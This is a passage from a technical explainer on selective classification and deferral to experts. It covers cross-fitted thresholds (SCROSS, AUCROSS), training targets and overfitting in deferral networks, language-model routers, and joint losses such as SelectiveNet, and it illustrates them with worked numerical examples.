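6. Train the final classifier on all the data and accept its answer when its confidence is at least θ.

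The formula for step 5 is

θ = (1/√2) · θ̂ + (1 − 1/√2) · (θ₁ + θ₂)/2

The weights, about 0.71 and 0.29, come from a theorem on quantile estimates that Pugnana and Ruggieri take from earlier statistical work. In large samples, the quantile of the whole and the average of the two halves are almost the same, and these weights minimise the random variation in the small remaining difference. If θ̂ is 0.800 and the halves give 0.790 and 0.820, the threshold is about 0.801. The correction is usually tiny, so the main benefit of SCROSS is that both the threshold and the classifier can use the whole training set.

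Pugnana and Ruggieri tested SCROSS with five folds on eight datasets, seven of them tables of census or credit data and one a collection of cat and dog photographs. They compared it mainly with an ordinary confidence threshold chosen on a validation set, but also with SelectiveNet and another jointly trained network. Each dataset had six target coverages, making 48 comparisons. SCROSS came closest to the target coverage in 19, SelectiveNet in 17, the other network in 13 and the validation-set threshold in 11, with ties counted for every tied method.

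These counts make SCROSS look better than the size of the misses does. Averaged over all 48 comparisons, SCROSS missed the target by 2.7 percentage points, and so did the validation-set threshold. Grouping the datasets shows where they differed:

| Datasets | Average miss, SCROSS | Average miss, validation-set threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, GiveMe, UCICredit | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Cats and dogs | 2.7 points | 4.8 points |
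| Lending, CSDS1, CSDS2, CSDS3 | 4.5 points | 4.0 points |

In the four datasets in the last row, the test cases came from a later period than the training cases. On Lending and CSDS1, the two methods missed by nearly the same amount at every target, which suggests that the cases had changed. A threshold set on old data cannot correct for such a change. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that the methods may also have missed on CSDS1 and CSDS2, where one class is rare, because there were few examples from which to estimate extreme quantiles.

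SCROSS's advantage on the cat and dog photographs is hard to interpret. At the lowest target, SCROSS answered 79.4% of the photographs with 99.4% accuracy, while the validation-set method answered 82.2% with 95.9% accuracy. A different threshold cannot explain the gap in accuracy. The validation-set method's accuracy fell slightly as it deferred more photographs, so its classifier's confidence ranked them badly. The two classifiers came from separate training runs on different amounts of data, and the comparison probably depends on how those runs turned out.

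*AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) presents a related algorithm, AUCROSS. It suits tasks such as credit scoring, where the order of the scores matters more than the predicted class. The goal is a high AUC (the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one) among the accepted cases. AUCROSS pools cross-fitted scores, finds the band of scores that lowers the AUC most, and defers the cases inside it.

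Most of AUCROSS's benefit comes from the choice of band. On the GiveMe credit data at 75% target coverage, AUCROSS had an AUC of 90.4% among accepted cases, compared with 73.4% for SCROSS. A version that set the same kind of band on a validation set also reached 90.4%. Pugnana and Ruggieri recommend AUCROSS for tabular data and the validation-set version for images, where training a separate network for each fold takes too long.

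### The fold models are not the final classifier

Each fold model is trained on less data than the final classifier, so its error rate on new cases will usually be a little higher. The pooled labels should therefore slightly overstate the final classifier's error rate. A deferral model trained on them will tend to defer too often, which is safer than accepting almost everything.

How much accuracy a fold model loses depends on the classifier and the number of folds. OFA-Base was 74.03% accurate after training on half of the data and 75.18% after training on all of it, so two folds worked almost as well as ten. Coverage at 1% risk was 27.64% with two folds and 27.71% with ten. Dancette and colleagues warn that classifiers with less pretraining may need more folds.

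Accuracy can drop much more for some groups of cases than it does on average. Suppose all the photographs from one clinic fall into the same fold. The fold model is trained without any photographs from that clinic's camera and may get 40% of them wrong. The final classifier is trained on those photographs and gets only 10% of the clinic's new ones wrong. The deferral model would then send many of the new photographs to the specialist unnecessarily. If the goal is to handle cases from clinics that are not in the training data, the higher error rate is the right one to use.

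The fold models and the final classifier can also make different mistakes, even when they are equally accurate. If each is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 photographs and they share 700 of those errors, 300 labels mark mistakes that the final classifier would not make, and another 300 miss mistakes that it would. Differences that vary at random from one training run to the next do limited harm, because a deferral model could not learn them anyway and the shared errors still show which photographs are hard. A weakness that only the final classifier has is a bigger problem, because the labels do not reflect it.

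The labels and inputs can also come from different models. In *Learning from Your Peers*, the labels come from the fold models, but the inputs come from the final classifier, which has fitted every training question. Because the labels are corrected for overfitting and the inputs are not, the deferral model learns to rely less on confidence than it should on new questions.

Using the fold models' inputs would remove this disagreement, but it works only for some inputs. Developers can pool confidences, since a confidence of 0.9 means roughly the same thing in any fold model. They cannot simply pool internal features, because separately trained networks usually encode information differently. SCROSS and cross-validated Platt scaling avoid the problem because they use only output scores.

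The tests with many adversarial questions suggest that these mismatches can hurt performance. The table gives OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk. "Mixed labels" refers to the classifier trained on A, with peer labels for A and its own labels for B.

| Adversarial questions | Held-out | Peer labels | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.86% | 32.92% | 32.05% |
| 10% | 23.53% | 25.38% | 24.34% |
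| One third | 9.18% | 9.44% | 11.24% |
| One half | 5.56% | 3.51% | 5.07% |
| Two thirds | 3.03% | 0.08% | 1.89% |

Peer labels worked better than held-out training when adversarial questions were rare, but worse when at least half the test questions were adversarial. Adding the classifier's own labels on part B recovered some of the lost performance. Dancette and colleagues suggest that these labels help the deferral model capture the classifier's real uncertainty. But on part B both the labels and the inputs came from a classifier that had not fitted the questions, so either could explain the improvement. The mixed labels did not consistently help OFA-Base, and they lowered its score when the threshold was fixed and half the questions were adversarial.

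Pugnana and Ruggieri test this directly for thresholds by varying the number of folds. The table shows the share of test cases answered when the target is 75%.

| Folds | GiveMe | CSDS2 | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 52.1% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 58.6% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 62.0% | 79.4% |
| 7 | 74.7% | 62.3% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 62.4% | 65.8% |

On GiveMe, the number of folds hardly mattered. On CSDS2, coverage rose by ten points between two and five folds and then levelled off. Coverage was lower with two folds because the fold models were trained on too little data. The remaining shortfall must have other causes, such as the later test period.

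On the cat and dog photographs, coverage was too high with two folds, probably because a network trained on half of the photographs was less confident on new ones than the final network, which made the threshold too low. With ten folds, each fold model had 90% of the data and should have matched the final network most closely, yet coverage was nine points too low. One possible explanation is that the pooled confidences average over ten networks, while the final classifier is a single network that may be more or less confident than average. Adding folds does not remove this variation. When a network is confident about nearly every photograph, a small shift in its confidence can also move many of them across the threshold.

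Coverage also depended on the type of classifier, and Pugnana and Ruggieri note that simpler classifiers generally stayed closer to the target. On GiveMe, coverage with logistic regression was within 0.2 percentage points of every target, but with ResNet, a neural network, it was 75.2% at a target of 95% and 52.5% at a target of 75%. They split this dataset at random, so a change over time cannot explain the shortfall.

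Running the final classifier on 500 new, unlabelled cases would reveal most of these large misses. If the true coverage were 75%, the measured coverage would usually be within four percentage points of it.

### Keeping the fold models

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to not train a final classifier. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, keep all K fold models and use them as a mixture, which amounts to picking one at random for each new case. The models that handle new cases are then the same ones tested on the left-out folds.

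Each of their models either defers or gives a set of possible outcomes, such as a range for the length of a hospital stay. Feng and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of accepted cases in which this set contains the true outcome. To avoid confusion with the share of cases answered, call it the hit rate. Let aᵢ be the probability that the fold model accepts left-out example i, and let hᵢ be 1 if its set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With folds of equal size, the estimate is

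hit rate = Σᵢ aᵢ · hᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

where both sums run over the examples in all the folds. If every set contained exactly one class, the hit rate would be one minus the selective risk, so the same calculation could estimate the error rate of an ordinary deferral system. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution in large samples, which gives a confidence interval. The fold models share most of their training data and so depend on one another, but the effect of this on the estimate becomes negligible as the sample grows.

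On intensive-care records split into five folds, the method gave an estimated hit rate of 95.3% for predicting death in hospital (95% confidence interval 94.9% to 95.7%). The hit rate on separate test patients was 95.0%. For length of stay, the estimate was 79.9% (interval 79.2% to 80.5%), and the test result was 79.5%. The intervals were about half as wide as those for single-fold models because they used all five folds of data.

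A mixture has drawbacks for a hospital. Each model is trained on only four-fifths of the data, staff have to store and maintain five models, and two identical patients can get different decisions if different models handle them.

### What cross-fitting costs

Suppose that training time is proportional to the amount of data. Each of the N fold models uses a share (N − 1)/N of the data, and the final classifier uses all of it. The total is

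N · (N − 1)/N + 1 = N

times the cost of training one classifier on everything. In Pugnana and Ruggieri's test on cat and dog photographs, SCROSS with five folds took 5.8 times as long as the validation-set method. Developers can train the fold models in parallel, and they can discard them afterwards, so the finished system is no slower. For a classifier like OFA-Base, using two folds instead of ten would cut the training cost by about four-fifths with almost no loss of coverage.

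Deferral models trained with cross-fitting still need other held-out data. Dancette and colleagues used their 21,878 validation questions to decide when to stop training the deferral model and to choose the threshold.

In the earlier example, a hospital has 3,000 photographs and a classifier that is right on 95% of new ones. If it set aside 600 photographs for the threshold, it would have 2,400 left for cross-fitting. Those would yield about 120 errors, four times as many as a held-out set of 600. Held-out training seemed to require about 350, so the hospital would still have to use a very simple deferral model or none.

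Cross-fitting is impossible if a supplier provides a finished classifier that nobody can retrain. With a pretrained model, developers can usually repeat only the fine-tuning on their own data. Leaving a fold out of fine-tuning gives labels uncontaminated by training only if the fold's examples were also absent from the pretraining data.

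## Simpler deferral models and better training targets

A deferral model can still overfit the data it is trained on, even when developers use held-out data or cross-fitting. They can reduce this risk by using a simpler model, a less noisy training target or more informative inputs. In an experiment with two image classifiers, even a small network overfit badly.

### Three targets for a small network

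In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which a small, fast image classifier can pass an image to a larger one, the expert. The ideal rule is to defer when the expert's probability of being right exceeds the classifier's by more than the cost c. Making this comparison directly would require running the expert on every image, which deferral is meant to avoid, so they trained a small network g to predict the result from the classifier's output.

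They tried three training targets:

- **Difference in correctness.** The target is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. The network minimises squared error, and the system defers when g(x) > c.
- **Difference in true-class probability.** The target is the expert's probability for the true class minus the classifier's. The network minimises absolute error, and the system again defers when g(x) > c.
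- **Expert's confidence.** The target is the expert's highest class probability. The network minimises squared error, and the system defers when g(x) exceeds the classifier's own confidence by more than c.

The table gives the targets for four invented photographs, all of which show glaucoma.

| Classifier's probability of glaucoma | Expert's probability of glaucoma | Difference in correctness | Difference in true-class probability | Expert's confidence |
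|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | −1 | −0.58 | 0.98 |

The difference in correctness is 1 whether the expert raises the probability of glaucoma from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.05 to 0.95. The difference in true-class probability is 0.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The expert's confidence doesn't depend on the true class, so an expert that is 98% confident in a wrong answer still gets a target of 0.98. But developers could compute the confidence target for unlabelled photographs, which are usually easier to get. If the expert is a person who gives only an answer, the difference in correctness is the only target available.

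### Overfitting with 64 and 16 hidden units

In the main experiment, the classifier was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The expert was trained on every image in the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the other images. When that fraction was 2% or 4%, the learned rules did better than deferring based on the classifier's confidence, especially at low deferral rates, because the network could learn to defer mostly dog images.

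At 8%, the expert was better on the other classes, and predicting where it would beat the classifier was harder. The network trained on the difference in correctness severely overfitted and failed to generalise to the test images. Jitkrittum and colleagues had trained it on 10,000 held-out images, so labels from examples the classifier had already fitted cannot explain the failure.

The network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units, but it took 1,011 inputs: the entropy of the classifier's probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), the ten highest probabilities, and a yes-or-no input for each class the classifier might predict. This gave it about 65,800 adjustable parameters, more than six per training image. About 64,000 of them were weights on the predicted class, and each class had only about ten training images on average.

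Ten images give only a rough estimate of a difference in correctness. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of images and the expert on 75%, independently of each other. The target is then 1 for 22.5% of images, −1 for 17.5% and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.63, so the average over ten images has a standard error of 0.20, four times the real difference. Among 1,000 classes, chance would make deferral look at least 0.40 better than it is for about 20 of them. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 640 similar images.

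Jitkrittum and colleagues had already tried to limit overfitting by adding an L2 penalty, which raises the loss when the weights grow large, and by training for only 20 passes through the data. They report that limiting the network's capacity helps, but they do not compare different sizes or penalties, so their results don't show how small the network would have to be.

### The excess-risk bound

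For the difference in correctness, Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess risk, which is how much worse the learned rule does on average than the ideal one, counting errors and deferral costs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ 2 · √( A + 4 · inf { ε + B · √(2 · log N(G, ε) / n) } + O(√(log(1/δ) / n)) )

where the infimum is over all ε > 0. The terms are:

- G is the set of functions the network can represent, and n is the number of held-out examples.
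- A is the average squared distance between the ideal difference in accuracy and the best approximation to it in G.
- B is the largest possible squared error on one example.
- N(G, ε) is the covering number, the number of functions needed to have one within ε of every function in G. It measures capacity.

The paper's statement of the bound leaves out the "ε +" inside the braces, although its proof includes it. Without that term, one could choose ε so large that a single function covers all of G. The logarithm would then be zero, and the bound would no longer depend on the capacity of G.

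A more flexible network can lower A because it can come closer to the ideal rule, but its larger covering number raises the second term. More held-out examples reduce the second term but not A. The bound shrinks slowly as n grows because n is under two square roots. For a finite set of candidate functions with A = 0, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

The bound is too loose to help choose a network size. Suppose developers use 10,000 examples to pick from just 1,000 fixed functions, and take B = 4, since both the target and the prediction lie between −1 and 1. Even without A and the last term, the bound is about 1.54, although the excess risk can never exceed 1 if deferral carries no penalty.

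### Noisy labels or graded targets

A graded target can reduce the noise because it changes gradually when one model narrowly overtakes the other. ConfidNet's graded target, for example, gave a slightly better ranking than correctness labels on CIFAR-10. The loss can matter even more than the target. On ImageNet, switching to the steep slope loss made a larger difference while the correctness labels stayed the same.

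However, graded targets can introduce bias. The ideal rule depends on the average difference in correctness, which generally isn't the same as the average difference in true-class probability. Minimising absolute error also makes the network predict the target's median instead of its mean. Suppose that, on similar photographs, the expert's true-class probability is 0.05 higher than the classifier's in 60% of cases and 0.50 lower in the other 40%. The median difference is +0.05, which favours the expert, but the mean is −0.17, which favours the classifier.

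If a network trained to predict the expert's confidence can't learn where the expert is strong, it will tend to output a constant, and the system then ranks images by the classifier's confidence. A network trained on the difference in correctness has no such fallback. If its output is constant, it can't rank the images at all, and if it has fitted noise, it can rank them worse than the classifier's confidence would.

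### Why a single "defer" label loses information

Another option is to label each training example "defer" or "keep", based on whether the classifier and the expert each got it right, and train a model to predict the label. Charusaie and Samadi proved that no way of assigning these labels always provides enough information to find the best rule for new cases.

Suppose the label is "defer" when only the expert is right and "keep" otherwise. Consider two populations in which the input gives no clue about who will be right:

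| | Both right | Only the classifier right | Only the expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Population 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In both populations, a random third of the examples get the label "defer", so the labels don't distinguish the populations, however many examples a model is trained on. But the best rule is to defer everything in population 1 and keep everything in population 2. Deferring everything gives an error rate of 0 in population 1 and 2/3 in population 2, while keeping everything gives 1/3 in both.

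The label could also be "defer" when both are right, when both are wrong, or in both situations. Charusaie and Samadi construct a similar pair of populations for each choice. They give the wrong rule's error rate as 2/3 in both populations, but it is 1/3 in population 1. This mistake does not affect the conclusion that the labels can fail to show which rule is better.

These labels can still be nearly perfect for the sample that produced them, and the information they discard matters only for new cases. Charusaie and Samadi show that, when the share of deferrals is limited, labels chosen by comparing the two losses are within 1/n of the best possible result on n training examples.

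Jitkrittum and colleagues' difference in correctness avoids the problem because it can take three values. Its average is +1/3 in population 1 and −1/3 in population 2, which gives the right decision in both when deferral carries no penalty. Developers can also estimate the classifier's and the expert's accuracy separately and compare them. In selective classification, the usual correctness label is enough.

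### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues use both correctness records in a different way. They make two weighted copies of the held-out data. One gives high weight to examples on which the classifier did well, and the other to examples on which the expert did well. A model s then learns to tell which copy an example came from, by minimising the average of

exp(−ℓ_c/γ) · λ₊(s(x)) + exp(−ℓ_e/γ_e) · λ₋(s(x))

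Here ℓ_c and ℓ_e are the classifier's and expert's losses on the example. The penalty λ₊ is small when s(x) is high, and λ₋ is small when s(x) is low. The constants γ and γ_e control how quickly the weights fall as the losses rise. A low score means the example is more typical of the expert's copy, so the system defers when s(x) is below a threshold. The method is called density-ratio estimation because s(x) reflects the ratio between the densities of the two copies at x.

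Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and both constants are 0.5. A right answer then has a weight of 1, and a wrong one has a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.135. If the classifier is right on 70% of similar photographs and the expert on 90%, their average weights are 0.741 and 0.914. The classifier's copy accounts for 0.741/(0.741 + 0.914), or about 45% of the total, and a share below one half means the expert is more accurate.

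With equal constants, the method can depart from the ideal rule when deferral has a cost. Soen and colleagues show that, with squared loss for λ and as the constants approach zero, the rule is to defer when

p − q ≤ τ · (p + q)

where p and q are the classifier's and expert's probabilities of being right and τ is the threshold. With τ = −0.1, the system defers a photograph with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30 but keeps one with 0.80 and 0.90, although the expert's advantage is the same. For 0/1 losses, Soen and colleagues prove that the right pair of unequal constants recovers the ideal rule at any chosen cost.

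Their main experiments used equal constants of 0.5 and the same kind of small network as Jitkrittum and colleagues. The data were CIFAR-100 and medical images, including skin lesion photographs (DermaMNIST) and tissue slides (PathMNIST). On clean data, the methods performed similarly. When the training data had wrong labels or rare classes, or when the expert was a specialist, the density-ratio method usually ranked first or second.

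Its closest competitor, the difference in correctness, did better on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on the skin images with a specialist expert, though its results on the skin images varied more between runs. It failed badly on the tissue slides with a specialist expert, and Soen and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. One of the two versions of their own method, which measured the losses ℓ_c and ℓ_e differently, also did poorly there. That version had beaten the other elsewhere, so developers would still need fresh data to choose between them.

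### Fewer inputs, better inputs and early stopping

The simplest learned deferral model uses only the classifier's confidence and has two parameters, as Platt scaling does. It normally keeps examples in the same order as the classifier's confidence ranks them. Adding the predicted class as an input lets the model learn that the expert is better on some classes. Internal features and the original image can provide more information, but a model that uses them usually has many more parameters.

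Removing weak inputs can therefore shrink a model more than narrowing its hidden layers does. If Jitkrittum and colleagues had replaced the 1,000 class inputs with a single "dog or not" input, their network would have had about 1,900 parameters instead of 65,800. Developers who don't know in advance which groups matter could use a stronger penalty on the weights on the class inputs.

Early stopping limits how closely a model fits its sample. Developers check the model's ranking on separate examples after each pass through the data and keep the version that did best. The examples used for these checks can't be used for training. A hospital with 2,000 held-out photographs, 200 of which the classifier got wrong, might train the deferral model on 1,500 and use 500 for the checks. The 500 would contain only about 50 errors, so small differences between versions would be mostly noise.

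### Learned routers and nearest neighbours

A language-model router chooses which of several language models should answer a query, usually before any of them has run. It faces the same problem as a deferral model with several experts. Researchers have compared complex routers with k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which looks up the k most similar training queries and picks the model that did best on them. Most routers measure similarity with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

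In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) scored routers out of 100 on how well they traded answer quality against cost. Averaged over ten text benchmarks, kNN with k = 100 scored 52.68 and linear regression 53.14. A small neural network scored 51.71, a graph network 51.82, and two attention-based networks 50.18 and 47.25.

kNN can overfit too. With k = 10, its average fell to 49.23, and on one benchmark it scored 39.67, below the 41.98 for random choice. With k = 100, it scored 56.18 there. A larger k averages out more of the noise, much as a smaller network or a stronger penalty would.

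Li also trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others:

| Router | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 100 | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 |
| Linear regression | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 |
| Graph network, k = 100 | 76.20 | 72.38 | 3.82 |
| Small neural network | 76.45 | 72.23 | 4.22 |
| Attention network, k = 100 | 76.71 | 72.19 | 4.52 |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 |

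The routers were within a point of one another on familiar tasks but up to four points apart on new ones. Li's conclusion attributes the 6.67-point drop to "complex methods", but the drop occurred with a simple one, linear matrix factorisation, which learns a set of numbers for each language model and combines them linearly with the query's embedding.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from complexity on familiar tasks in *The Routing Plateau*, a larger comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. kNN averaged 76.95% accuracy, compared with 77.01% for the best method, and never ranked below third. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that always picks a model with a right answer if there is one. Noise in the correctness labels explained little of this gap. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per model on one benchmark and used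 the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained.

Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are good on average and have trouble predicting which will succeed on a particular hard query. To test whether more data and flexibility would help, they increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 queries and fine-tuned the network that processes the query. Fine-tuning added an average of 0.42 points across eight routers with the small training set and 0.72 with the large one. This fits the idea that flexible models need more data, but the gains are small. With the large training set, the fine-tuned routers averaged 69.38%, and kNN without fine-tuning did equally well.

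On unfamiliar tasks, the choice of input can matter more than the choice of router. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) left one family of tasks at a time out of the training data. They compared two inputs: ordinary embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, and the internal state of a language model after it had read the query. The table shows answer quality minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels, on two benchmarks. Always using the best single model scored 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7575 on SPROUT.

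| Router | RouterBench, ordinary embedding | RouterBench, internal state | SPROUT, ordinary embedding | SPROUT, internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 100 | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |

With ordinary embeddings, kNN did no better on new tasks than always using the best single model. On familiar tasks, more than 95% of a query's nearest neighbours came from its own task family. When that family was absent, most neighbours came from a single other family, which was rarely the best guide for choosing a model. Ridge regression, a linear method with an L2 penalty, did better on new tasks.

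Switching to the internal state raised kNN's score by 0.039 on RouterBench and 0.020 on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues chose the layer after exploring RouterBench, so the result on SPROUT is the cleaner test. A more complex router that also used internal states scored 0.7829 on SPROUT, better than any of the simple methods, but only 0.6949 on RouterBench.

These results qualify Li's finding that kNN is the most robust router. Li does not compare the routers' scores on new tasks with the score from always using the best single model, so a small drop in a router's score may be partly due to it favouring the strongest model everywhere.

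Other studies also found lower performance on new tasks. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers models that read images and text, one learned router scored 73.26 on 11 familiar datasets and 68.88 on three new ones, though the new datasets may have been harder. *SeLMRoute* (2026) reports lower accuracy on datasets left out of training, and describes leaving out a whole domain, such as mathematics or code, as an even harder test.

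### When confidence alone is enough

A threshold on the classifier's confidence is a single number, so it has little room to overfit. It ignores the expert, but this does not always make deferral worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that deferring by the classifier's true probability of being right is optimal if that probability ranks cases in the same order as the classifier's advantage over the expert. This holds, for example, when the expert is equally accurate on every case. In their tests on standard ImageNet and CIFAR-100, where the expert was a generalist, learned rules did little or no better than confidence.

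A confidence threshold does worse when the expert's accuracy varies. With the dog specialist, and with the partly trained expert in Narasimhan and colleagues' tests, it deferred images outside the expert's specialty. Wrong labels caused a similar problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The classifier had low confidence on images from those classes, so a confidence threshold deferred them even though the expert could do no better. The learned rules could avoid deferring images with extremely low confidence.

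In a third test, most classes had 50 training images each, while the others had 500. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes, and the rule trained on the difference in correctness learned to send it more images from those classes.

A hospital with too few held-out errors to train a network could still adjust slightly for differences in the specialist's accuracy. It could divide its photographs into five groups, for example by clinic, and measure the specialist's accuracy in each. The system would then defer when that accuracy exceeded the classifier's confidence by more than c. This adds only five numbers to estimate. With 200 photographs in each group and a specialist who is right on 90% of them, each estimate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The classifier's confidence would have to be roughly calibrated on new cases, and the rule would miss any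 weakness of the specialist that the groups do not capture.

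## Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

In joint training, one network learns to classify and to defer from the same examples, so the deferral rule can have too few classifier errors to learn from, as described earlier. Some joint losses cause the opposite problem, in which the classifier learns too little.

### A "defer" output and its ideal value

Mozannar and Sontag give the network one softmax output for each class and one for "defer", which together sum to one. Write s_y for the output on the true class and s_D for the output on "defer". The loss on one example is

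loss = −log s_y − [expert right] · log s_D

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The system defers when s_D is at least as large as every class output.

To find the best outputs with unlimited data, take all cases with the same input. Let η_k be the share whose true class is k, and let q be the share on which the expert is right. The average loss is

−Σ_k η_k · log s_k − q · log s_D

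The weights η_k add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + q. A sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight:

s_k = η_k / (1 + q)

s_D = q / (1 + q)

The denominators are the same, so the system defers exactly when q is at least as large as the highest η_k, which means the expert is at least as accurate as the best possible classifier. This is the ideal rule when there is no penalty for asking the expert.

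Suppose 60% of a group of indistinguishable blurred photographs show glaucoma, and the specialist is right on 90% of them. The ideal outputs are 0.6/1.9 ≈ 0.32 for "glaucoma", 0.21 for "no glaucoma" and 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers.

### What happens when the network fits every example

The following is a calculation, not an experimental result. If the network is flexible enough to give every training photograph its own outputs, it can minimise the loss on each photograph separately.

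| | Smallest loss when | Output on true class | Output on "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert was right | −log s_y − log s_D is smallest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expert was wrong | −log s_y is smallest | 1 | 0 |

These outputs don't depend on how hard the photograph is for the classifier. A sharp photograph and a blurred one get the same outputs if the specialist was right on both. The training signal therefore shows where the expert makes mistakes but no longer where the classifier does.

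A network might also memorise the true classes without memorising the expert's individual mistakes. For the blurred photographs, it would learn only that the specialist is right 90% of the time. With η = 1 for the true class, the ideal formula then gives 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 on the true class and 0.47 on "defer". The network therefore classifies every blurred training photograph itself, because the classifier looks perfect on the training data and only a perfect expert could match it.

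On a new photograph, the network has no memorised answer and may split its output between the classes, for example 0.30 and 0.23, which leaves "defer" as the largest output at 0.47. So a network that has fitted every training example can still defer sensibly, but this depends on how its class outputs behave on new cases.

Mozannar and Sontag also try multiplying the −log s_y term by a constant α on examples the expert got right. A network that fits every example would then put α/(1 + α) on the true class and 1/(1 + α) on "defer". With α = 0.5, these are 1/3 and 2/3, so the network would defer on every training example the expert got right. Changing α breaks the tie but adds no information about which cases are hard for the classifier.

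### Experiments that bear on the calculation

Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR-10. Their network, when trained as an ordinary classifier until it fitted the data, classified 90.47% of test images correctly. Their simulated expert was perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed at random on the others. The jointly trained system was about one percentage point more accurate on average than a system that compared separate confidence estimates for the classifier and the expert.

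A network with enough capacity to fit its training data can therefore still learn a useful deferral rule. But this expert made the task easy, because deferring was always safe on the expert's own classes and almost always a mistake on the others, where the expert was right only a tenth of the time. A rule could do well by recognising the class, without learning where the classifier fails.

Another loss in the same experiment did fail completely. It gives the network two further outputs, r_keep and r_defer, which sum to one:

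loss = r_keep · (−log s_y) + r_defer · [expert wrong]

The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so the network learned never to defer. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the loss function, which can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Still, the process they describe depends on the classifier fitting its training images, and it is the closest experimental match to the calculation.

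They also ran an experiment that used held-out images for part of the deferral training. The expert imitated human annotators and was right on about 95.2% of images. One version of the system learned from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with predicted labels for the expert's mistakes, plus 5,000 images with real ones. It reached 96.29% accuracy. The other version learned from the 50,000 images first and then fine-tuned its deferral rule on the 5,000, reaching 96.03%. The difference is within the variation between splits, so fine-tuning on held-out images had no clear benefit. But the expert was so accurate that there was little room for improvement, and the two versions used different amounts of data for deferral.

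With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for separate confidence estimates. Overfitting should be worse with so little data, but both methods used the same images, so the result doesn't show how much either one overfitted. A direct test would compare the network's "defer" output on training images with its output on new ones, but none of these experiments reports that comparison.

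### SelectiveNet's three heads

SelectiveNet, from Geifman and El-Yaniv, learns when to abstain without using an expert's answers. Its shared layers feed three sets of output layers, called heads:

- The prediction head classifies the image.
- The selection head gives the deferral score, g.
- The auxiliary head also classifies the image, but only during training.

Write ℓᵢ for the prediction head's loss on example i and hᵢ for the auxiliary head's loss. The network minimises

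α · [ Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, c − φ̂)² ] + (1 − α) · (1/m) · Σ hᵢ

Here m is the number of examples, c is the target coverage and φ̂ is the average score. The first term is the selective risk, with the scores as weights. The network can lower it by classifying better or by giving low scores to examples with high losses. The second term is the coverage penalty described earlier, and the third trains the auxiliary head to classify every example. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

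Without the auxiliary head, they argue, the network would concentrate on a share c of the training examples before it learned accurate basic features, and would then tend to overfit "the wrong subset of the training set". Examples with low scores would have little influence on the shared layers, so the network might never learn to classify them. The auxiliary head prevents this by giving every example equal weight throughout training.

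Geifman and El-Yaniv report no results without the auxiliary head. They mention that a very small α leads to poor selective risk, but a small α weakens the selective loss, not the auxiliary loss.

The auxiliary head also doesn't help once the network has fitted the whole training set. If R is the current selective risk, raising gᵢ slightly changes it at the rate

(ℓᵢ − R) / Σ gᵢ

Training therefore raises the scores of examples whose loss is below R and lowers the scores of those whose loss is above it. Suppose a sharp photograph has a loss of 0.1 early in training and a blurred one has a loss of 0.9. If these losses later fall to 0.001 and 0.003, the difference between them, which pushes the two scores apart, shrinks by a factor of 400.

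In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness. They argue that SelectiveNet's loss can no longer identify the really difficult examples when training accuracy approaches 100%.

SelectiveNet nevertheless did well in its original tests. After Geifman and El-Yaniv reset its thresholds to correct for missed coverage targets, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for softmax confidence. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. But the softmax confidence came from a separately trained classifier, so SelectiveNet's advantage could come from a better classifier, a better score or both.

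### Softmax confidence from the same network

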